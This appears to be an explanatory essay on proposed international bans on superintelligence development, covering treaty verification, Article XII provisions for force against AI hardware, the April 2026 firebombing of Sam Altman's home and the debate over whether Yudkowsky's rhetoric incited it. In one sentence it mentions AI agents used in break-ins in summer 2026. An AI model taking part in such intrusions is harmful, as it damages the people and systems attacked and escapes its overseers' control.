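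Critics could object that a state with these powers might abuse them. Scher and colleagues answer that, without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Readers who don't would be accepting a certain harm from surveillance to prevent a tyranny that is only speculative.

### Chips, inspectors and disputes

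Members would have 120 days to move every large cluster into a declared facility and give the governing body a list of its chips, updated every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Factories that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or close, and so would data centers where inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because methods for checking chips remotely are still immature.

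A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, modeled on a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers would have a right to asylum. In an ordinary dispute, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The governing council could then order more monitoring, make the country surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

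The two versions differ on who sits on that council and how it votes. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most questions by majority vote, with no veto for any of the five. Scher and colleagues instead start with a council of two, the United States and China, which acts only when both agree. They argue that this reflects who leads in AI and makes the agreement easier to adapt.

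It also lets either country block a challenge inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the United States and China run their own verification programs and see everything the technical staff collect. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs, so an American company would need a Chinese official's permission to train a model much smaller than GPT-4. Neither government has shown any sign of wanting this.

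### Article XII and Protective Actions

Article XII authorizes any member state to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is working to build or deploy a superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or intends to do so imminently. This applies to governments and private groups, inside or outside member countries. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, seizing chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The wording is nearly the same in both versions.

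The If Anyone Builds It draft defines unauthorized AI development that breaks its training limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence, so the evidence need not show that anyone is close to building one. This trigger is far more precise than the op-ed's, a GPU cluster under construction, but it is also broad. It would cover a company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission. A hidden cluster on which nobody had started a training run would be a harder case, because the attacker would still have to show what the cluster was for.

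Members must try other measures before using force, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The article suggests trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but doesn't specify how long members must wait for these to work. A government that believed a training run would finish in two weeks could reasonably call the situation time-sensitive and skip them all.

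The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but the article doesn't require a warning to the people inside the data center. The attacker may not annex territory, permanently occupy it or use the attack as a pretext for changing the government. It must publish a statement that identifies the target and the conditions under which it will stop, though it may delay the statement for security reasons. The attack must end once officials confirm that the forbidden work has ended.

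The council can recommend an attack, but any member may attack on its own judgment without a prior vote, and the council reviews the action afterward. A government in Israel's position in 1981 could thus bomb before explaining its reasons. In the version with a council of two, the United States or China could apparently also veto a finding that its own attack had been unjustified.

In an emergency, the director-general of the technical staff may alone lower the training limits at once, for up to 30 days, before the council has to approve the change. A quick response makes sense if someone discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, but a training run already under way could become a violation and a possible ground for attack.

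Article XII's most important advance on the op-ed is that members agree beforehand not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression or retaliate against it. A member that cheated and lost a data center would therefore have far weaker grounds for complaint than Iraq did. The draft changes little for a country that never joined. It invokes the right of self-defense, but few lawyers would extend that right to such an attack, and the promise not to retaliate doesn't bind a government that never made it.

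A country may withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and Article XII still applies to it afterward. The If Anyone Builds It draft cites North Korea as a precedent, because the Security Council imposed sanctions on it in 2006 even though it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council approved those sanctions, so they are a weak precedent for an airstrike it has not approved.

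Article XII also does not specifically address nuclear-armed targets. It acknowledges that Protective Actions can escalate, and a footnote elsewhere in the If Anyone Builds It draft compares a non-signatory's creation of one superintelligence to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". The op-ed was blunter, but it at least stated that the allies should accept some risk of nuclear war.

Scher and colleagues considered leaving force out of the text, as many agreements do. They included it because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules. Yudkowsky gave the same reason for announcing the policy in advance.

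| | TIME essay | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intelligence that a country is building a GPU cluster | A rival's bid for AI dominance, such as fully automated AI research | Credible evidence of work toward superintelligence that breaks the agreed limits |
| Target | A rogue data center | A rival's AI project, and in the extreme case assets unrelated to AI | AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it |
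| Authority | Unstated | Each state decides for itself | Any member decides for itself, and a council reviews the action later |
| Prior steps | None in the essay; Yudkowsky later specified diplomacy | Covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks | Sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN, except in emergencies |
| Non-signatories | The main target | No treaty needed | Same rules as for members, including after withdrawal |
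| Nuclear risk | Allies should run some risk of nuclear war | Gradual escalation should keep the risk down | No rule for nuclear-armed targets |

### The debate in 2026

Nobody has adopted the agreement, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. They think a ban would have to cover every country. They estimate that the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country might need a couple of years if both the United States and China stopped.

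In its May 2026 summary, MIRI suggested reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would test inspection methods together and negotiate limits on training, with other countries joining later. None of the early steps involves a threat of force, so a government could take them without accepting Article XII or even believing that AI might kill everyone.

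The delay is a risk for MIRI's plan, which Scher and colleagues designed to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Once such a model exists, governments must also control who runs it, which would take much more intrusive measures. For example, a ban on new training would not have stopped the use of the AI agents behind the break-ins of summer 2026.

People who disagree about sabotage often agree about verification. A country that can prove it isn't cheating gives its rivals less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want data center inspections and ways to confirm where chips are, because they think these would make deterrence more stable. Delaney recommends research on verification whether one favors a pause like MIRI's or the threat of sabotage, because it would give governments the option of an agreement later.

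In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative to both threats and bans. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack as their nuclear forces became harder to destroy. Mueller also helped write RAND's 2025 criticism of MAIM.

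Their advice conflicts with MIRI's on how a country should arrange its chips. MIRI wants them in a few declared facilities, and the If Anyone Builds It draft notes that this would make them easier to destroy if a country cheated. The draft mentions Natanz and Fordow, the two sites where Iran had agreed to keep its working centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal. Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025, and a government deciding whether to declare its data centers would probably take that into account.

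## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the charge of incitement

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set a gate on fire and injured nobody. Police arrested a man who had written about human extinction by AI, and critics of Yudkowsky could now cite an actual attack when they accused him of encouraging violence.

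### The accused and the court case

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, that morning at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles from the house. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges he traveled to California to kill Altman. At the headquarters, he allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

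Moreno-Gama was carrying a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". According to prosecutors, he admitted in it to trying to kill Altman, called for killing other AI executives and investors, and asked readers to join him. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama allegedly emailed a version to his former college the same day.

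State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with eight counts, including two of attempted murder. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Newsday (2026) reported that those charges carried possible penalties of 19 years to life. The U.S. Attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

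The defense and prosecution disagree about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, saw no evidence of mental illness. In Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, she said he understood "what he believed his mission to be" and worked diligently to carry it out.

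Judge Kenneth Wine kept the suspect in custody in May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that Ward told the judge her client had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, while the prosecutor said the man had planned the attack for weeks. Wine accepted that the suspect might be seriously ill but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public.

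*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were considering whether he had help, because an unidentified young woman had phoned his hotel on his behalf two days before the attack. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covered the 8 July hearing, where the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defense was not seeking diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of July, neither the state case nor the federal one had reached trial.

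Reports of a shooting at or near Altman's house followed soon after the firebombing. Moreno-Gama was already in custody by then, and none of the charges against him concerns the shooting, so it is not evidence about his motives or the movement he had taken an interest in.

### What he wrote, and the groups he wrote to

Court filings quote Moreno-Gama warning of "impending extinction". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he called AI development "a race to the grave" and posted online as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. According to the criminal complaint, he also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example to show he was sincere. If prosecutors are right that he wrote all this, he shared Yudkowsky's fear, whatever part illness played.

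He had posted on a public Discord chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says that he had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group told Fortune (2026) that none of them contained explicit calls to violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act." People say similar things before a march, though the message looks ominous in hindsight. Moderators had once warned him about a message they found ambiguous, according to The Decoder (2026), and they banned him after the attack.

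He had also approached Stop AI, a separate protest group. The group says he asked on its forum earlier in 2026, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" A CNN story carried by KRDO reports that he stopped posting there after being told it would. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for".

Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him. Still, if their accounts are accurate, he found no encouragement to violence in either place. A critic can reply that the movement convinced him everyone was about to die, and that this belief was enough to lead him to violence.

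### The charge against the airstrike sentence

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had accused people like Yudkowsky of calling for violence in his 2023 essay, quickly drew a connection. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at around 50 percent, recalled that Andreessen treated the news of the PauseAI messages as conclusive evidence and posted something like "checks out". He also remembered Andreessen saying on Twitter in 2023 that the airstrike sentence was a call for violence.

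Shapira invited anyone who agreed with that description to debate him. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted. Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* records their conversation. Alioto did not hold Yudkowsky responsible for the firebombing or think he had called for vigilante attacks. He objected that the sentence was violent rhetoric, that such rhetoric is easy to misinterpret, and that someone had now misinterpreted it.

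Much of Alioto's case concerned limits missing from the essay. Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies, for civilians who work in the data center, or for countries that never signed the treaty, and had not required the coalition to vote. On Alioto's reading, if France stayed out and had a large cluster in Paris that was streaming video games, any member with an intelligence report could bomb it. He went somewhat too far in saying that the essay lets one country decide alone, since Yudkowsky didn't say who decides. Otherwise, Alioto read the text more accurately than Shapira, who kept describing the target as a country that had broken a treaty.

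Shapira answered that enforcing any law can end in violence. Under most possible outcomes of a proposed law, people comply and nobody gets hurt, but in one, somebody ignores every warning and the authorities use force. He thought it misleading to label the whole proposal by that one outcome. If he supported a policy of shooting a saboteur at the Hoover Dam, he would be supporting security for the dam, and nobody would normally describe that as calling for violence.

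Alioto said that he would. In his view, legal and justified violence is still violence. By this stage they mostly disagreed about a word, as people had in 2023. Shapira offered to accept the label if it applied to every law that the state might enforce by killing someone, though he thought this a pathological way to use the phrase.

Shapira's tree works best for people who live under the law in question. He admitted this when Alioto pressed him about France. He said that if only the United States and China signed and then bombed countries that had refused, one could fairly call that lawless. He would want a great many countries to join first. That condition is sensible, but the essay doesn't include it.

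Alioto also suggested that Yudkowsky should have asked for "sufficient enforcement" or even "military intervention". He would have agreed with that wording, and he accepted that it might include an airstrike. It would be less vivid and leave governments more options, but it would also hide from readers what they were being asked to support, which Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid. Shapira worried that a treaty with vague penalties might end up with a fine of a billion dollars a year, which a country that expected to get rich from superintelligence would happily pay.

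His most interesting argument was that people like Shapira are inconsistent, because they trace a path from today's AI to the end of the world but call it absurd to trace one from talk of airstrikes to a firebomb. Anyone who publishes in TIME should think about how an unstable reader might respond. But Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked an executive at home and wanted others to kill more of them, whereas Yudkowsky's sentence is about what allied governments should do to a data center in another country. If anything in the essay could move a frightened young man to such an act, it is more likely the prediction that everyone will die, which Alioto's rewording would keep.

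The public account of the case also contains no evidence that Moreno-Gama had read the essay. The U.S. Attorney's Office does not mention it in its summary of the complaint, nor do Newsday and Courthouse News in their reports on the hearings. He was 16 or 17 when TIME published it and joined PauseAI's server about a year later, so he could easily have come across it, or met the same ideas in many other places. The claim that the sentence contributed to the attack is a guess for now, though a trial might produce evidence of a link.

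The charge of incitement would fail legally even if the attacker had read the op-ed. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, American courts have allowed punishment for incitement only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The op-ed was three years old and asked governments to negotiate a treaty, so it falls far short of that standard.

### Whether belief in doom implies violence

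Other critics cared less about the wording. The writer Sarah Haider argued, in Shapira's paraphrase, that if she thought AI would probably kill everyone, she would be calling for violence, or at least condoning it, and that people with a high P(doom) should openly accept that conclusion. Mike Solana had made a similar argument. Under this argument, when people like Yudkowsky condemn an attack, it looks like evidence that they are insincere.

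When Shapira put this to Alioto, Alioto was thinking of airstrikes by governments and called it an absolutely valid argument. When Shapira explained that these critics meant attacks like the one on Altman's house, Alioto rejected it categorically. His change of answer shows how much more persuasive the argument is when "violence" is left vague. Someone who is sure that a foreign project will kill everyone has an obvious reason to want states to stop it by force, but they would have reason to support a firebombing only if they also believed it would help.

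Yudkowsky's reply, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, appeared three days after the attack. He first mocks a version of the argument that he thinks many opponents of regulation hold without noticing, which is that the belief in extinction from AI must be false because it might lead someone to violence. He points out that a fact can be true even if someone could use it to justify a crime. That is correct, but Haider's point was about what believers ought to do, and Yudkowsky needed to answer it separately.

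### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky begins his answer by quoting the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who observed that all taxes ultimately depend on a gun. As a boy Yudkowsky concluded that government is violence, and he still half agrees, but he now thinks the form of the violence matters. In a well-run country, he argues, the state's force is "predictable and avoidable". It comes from a few sources whose rules even a fairly dim person can learn, and citizens who pay their taxes don't get shot.

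Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules are fair. A peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest suffers a terrible injustice, but at least knows how to stay alive. A man who throws firebombs becomes one more thing for other people to fear, and nobody else can know his rules. Yudkowsky wrote that the public would be right to fear that. He wanted Altman to fear only the force of his country, state, county and city, as before, with one more law to obey, and not "fire in the night".

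This account is better than the one in his 2023 notes, which relied heavily on the word "lawful". An alliance cannot make an airstrike on a non-signatory lawful just by signing a treaty, but it can make the strike predictable. In his North Korean example, diplomats would first explain how much the unmonitored data center terrified the United States and China, and what the two countries would do to it. North Korea would then know what to expect and how to prevent it.

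The people at the data center might not be able to avoid a strike. Its technicians cannot close it, and neither can the people of Seoul, who might die if North Korea retaliated. Predictability alone also doesn't justify a threat. A mugger who demands a wallet at gunpoint makes a threat that is easy to understand and avoid. People put up with threats from the police because they more or less accept that the state may make the rules. Yudkowsky would need a reason why an alliance may make rules for a country outside it. In this essay, as in the first, his reason is that everyone will otherwise die.

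To show why governments should be blunt, he cites a historical view that Hitler read Britain's 1939 warnings about Poland himself, mistook their diplomatic politeness for weakness, and invaded. A reader pointed out in the comments that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing and fed Hitler translations from newspapers that favored appeasement. The correction matters for the North Korean case because a dictator surrounded by flatterers may dismiss even a plain ultimatum.

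Other readers questioned whether states have the virtue that Yudkowsky attributes to them. One, who lives in Russia, had found the distinction between lawful and unlawful violence strangely unintuitive. He or she put this down to Russian laws being written so that everybody breaks some of them, which lets the authorities punish whomever they like. Another reader cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king was violating. These examples do not refute Yudkowsky's claim, because he had limited it to high-functioning states. But they suggest that the important thing is accountable rules, which a government may lack and which, more rarely, its opponents may have.

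### Why one company is the wrong target

Yudkowsky then argues that only a universal ban could work. He sorts dangerous products by whom they can kill. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the matter is between them and the company. If it can kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks a treaty is needed. Under his proposed treaty, all the expensive chips used for large AIs would be kept in a limited number of data centers and run only under international supervision.

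The same reasoning counts against attacking anyone. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already sells every chip it can produce. If one AI company disappeared, its rivals would buy its share of the chips and hire its staff. No single researcher holds an indispensable secret either. If the person about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later. Yudkowsky asks his critics whether a headline about his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters would convince them that superintelligence would never be built.

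He is surely right that they would not. But several readers thought he had answered an easier question than the one a potential attacker would ask. They pointed out that the puppies in his comparison, killed to cure a child's cancer, have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has something to do with AI. One proposed a closer comparison, a man who kills cigarette smokers so that his daughter's cancer will not come back. Another thought an attacker might hope to frighten other executives, who want money and prestige but do not want to die for them. The same reader suggested that the attack might also have been meant to show how strongly the attacker held his beliefs, which fits the complaint's passage about leading by example.

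The argument that closing one laboratory could delay AI is harder for Yudkowsky to answer. One reader pointed out that if Google were in the lead, closing its laboratory might give the world months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. The reader was defending peaceful local campaigns, but a desperate person could use the same argument to justify violence. Another reader replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for a worldwide ban, while political violence makes building one harder.

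Somebody else asked what should happen if lawmakers refuse to act, given how much technology companies can spend on lobbying. The reply was that private violence would be even less likely to work, because anyone who tried to stop AI that way would have to fight the American and Chinese militaries, which is harder than winning over a legislature.

Yudkowsky also warns young readers about accelerationists who taunt them for not being violent. He argues that people taunt an opponent into a fight when they expect to gain from it, so the taunts are a sign that violence would help the accelerationists. This argument overestimates how calculating the people posting the taunts are. One of the posts he reproduced was a joke by someone who agreed with him, as another reader explained.

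He is more persuasive on the charge of "stochastic terrorism", the idea that harsh public criticism makes an attack by someone statistically likely. He says that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, and that they do ask. They can't succeed every time, because some of the population is mentally ill. If the possibility of one violent reader were a reason to keep quiet, nobody could warn the public about any serious danger.

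### Wrong, or merely useless?

In the essay, Yudkowsky deliberately argues against private violence almost entirely on the grounds that it would fail. He writes that some readers would be satisfied to hear that people who fear extinction have morals, that others would not believe it, and that "It would not work" is an answer for both. This may be the right argument to give somebody considering an attack, since hearing that violence is wrong will not dissuade a person who has already decided that morality permits it.

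People on Twitter asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work. According to a reader who followed the exchange, Yudkowsky replied that he had not said that and linked to his old essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

In that essay, from 2008, he argues that human brains evolved to seize power and to find noble reasons for doing so. A person's conclusion that some terrible act would serve the greater good is therefore much less trustworthy than it feels. Someone who knows this should follow a rule against the act even when convinced that breaking it would help. He applies this to the philosopher's puzzle in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five, and says his own unreliable brain can't reach the certainty the puzzle requires. He includes the words "among humans" because a mind without this defect might not need the rule.

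The 2008 rule goes considerably further than *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. It forbids an attack even if the attacker has an excellent argument that it would work, so the prohibition no longer depends on the chip market or public opinion. It still won't satisfy readers who think that murdering Altman would wrong Altman, however reliable the killer's reasoning, because the rule forbids the act on the grounds that the person contemplating it is probably mistaken and has little to do with the victim. Yudkowsky's answer about secretly bombing the Wuhan laboratory is also hard to reconcile with the rule, although the question involved a time machine and therefore assumed unusual certainty.

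The 2008 argument also applies to the presidents and generals who would order an airstrike. They have human brains too, and are at least as likely as anyone else to find noble reasons for using power. If that is a reason to forbid a private person from killing for the greater good, it is also a reason to require votes, independent evidence and review for an airstrike, none of which the op-ed asks for.

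Other people in AI safety said simply that trying to murder Altman was evil. The reader who described the Twitter exchange was torn. He suspected that ordinary morality still applies in an emergency for deep reasons, such as people's greater need to trust each other, but he wasn't sure he could prove it. He also saw why long arguments about effectiveness make people nervous. If a speaker needs several pages to explain why terrorism is a bad idea, he isn't relying on the moral rules everyone else uses, and listeners can't tell what the next clever argument will lead him to conclude. Yudkowsky could have reassured them with one plain sentence near the top.

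### Does violent protest work?

Yudkowsky's reply depends heavily on the claim that violence fails. He writes that "statistics show" nonviolent movements to be more successful, especially in states with functioning police, but he cites no study, and several readers asked for one. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and judged that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones had succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. These were mass campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, which are very different from one man attacking with a firebomb. The lower success rate of violent campaigns may also partly reflect movements turning violent because their cause was already going badly.

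Readers offered counterexamples to Yudkowsky's claim. The American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks won by force, and former members of the Weather Underground, which bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, later held good university posts. Someone replied that the revolutions took place before modern policing, which puts them outside the claim. Some of the Weathermen did well afterward, but that doesn't show that the bombings achieved their aims.

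Experiments address public sympathy more directly. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues pooled laboratory studies in which people read news articles about real or hypothetical protests and then reported how favorably they viewed the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. This effect is small but statistically very clear. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12.

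Yudkowsky could use the first number with some confidence. The interval for the second includes modest harm, no effect and a slight benefit, so it doesn't establish that violence backfires. It does suggest that a movement that turns violent gives up the support it could have won peacefully. These results measure what people think just after reading an article, not whether governments change their policies or frightened executives change theirs. One skeptic added that successful violent groups can intimidate people into not calling them violent, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works.

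A reader who had reviewed this literature thought it 80 percent likely that violent protests don't work and 90 percent likely that peaceful ones do, but only 40 percent likely that violent protests backfire. Another reader thought even those numbers were too confident for such weak data. The first reader had found no decent direct evidence about a movement in which nearly everyone is peaceful and a few people are not, which was the situation PauseAI and Yudkowsky were in after 10 April. He guessed that such a movement would do better with no violence at all.
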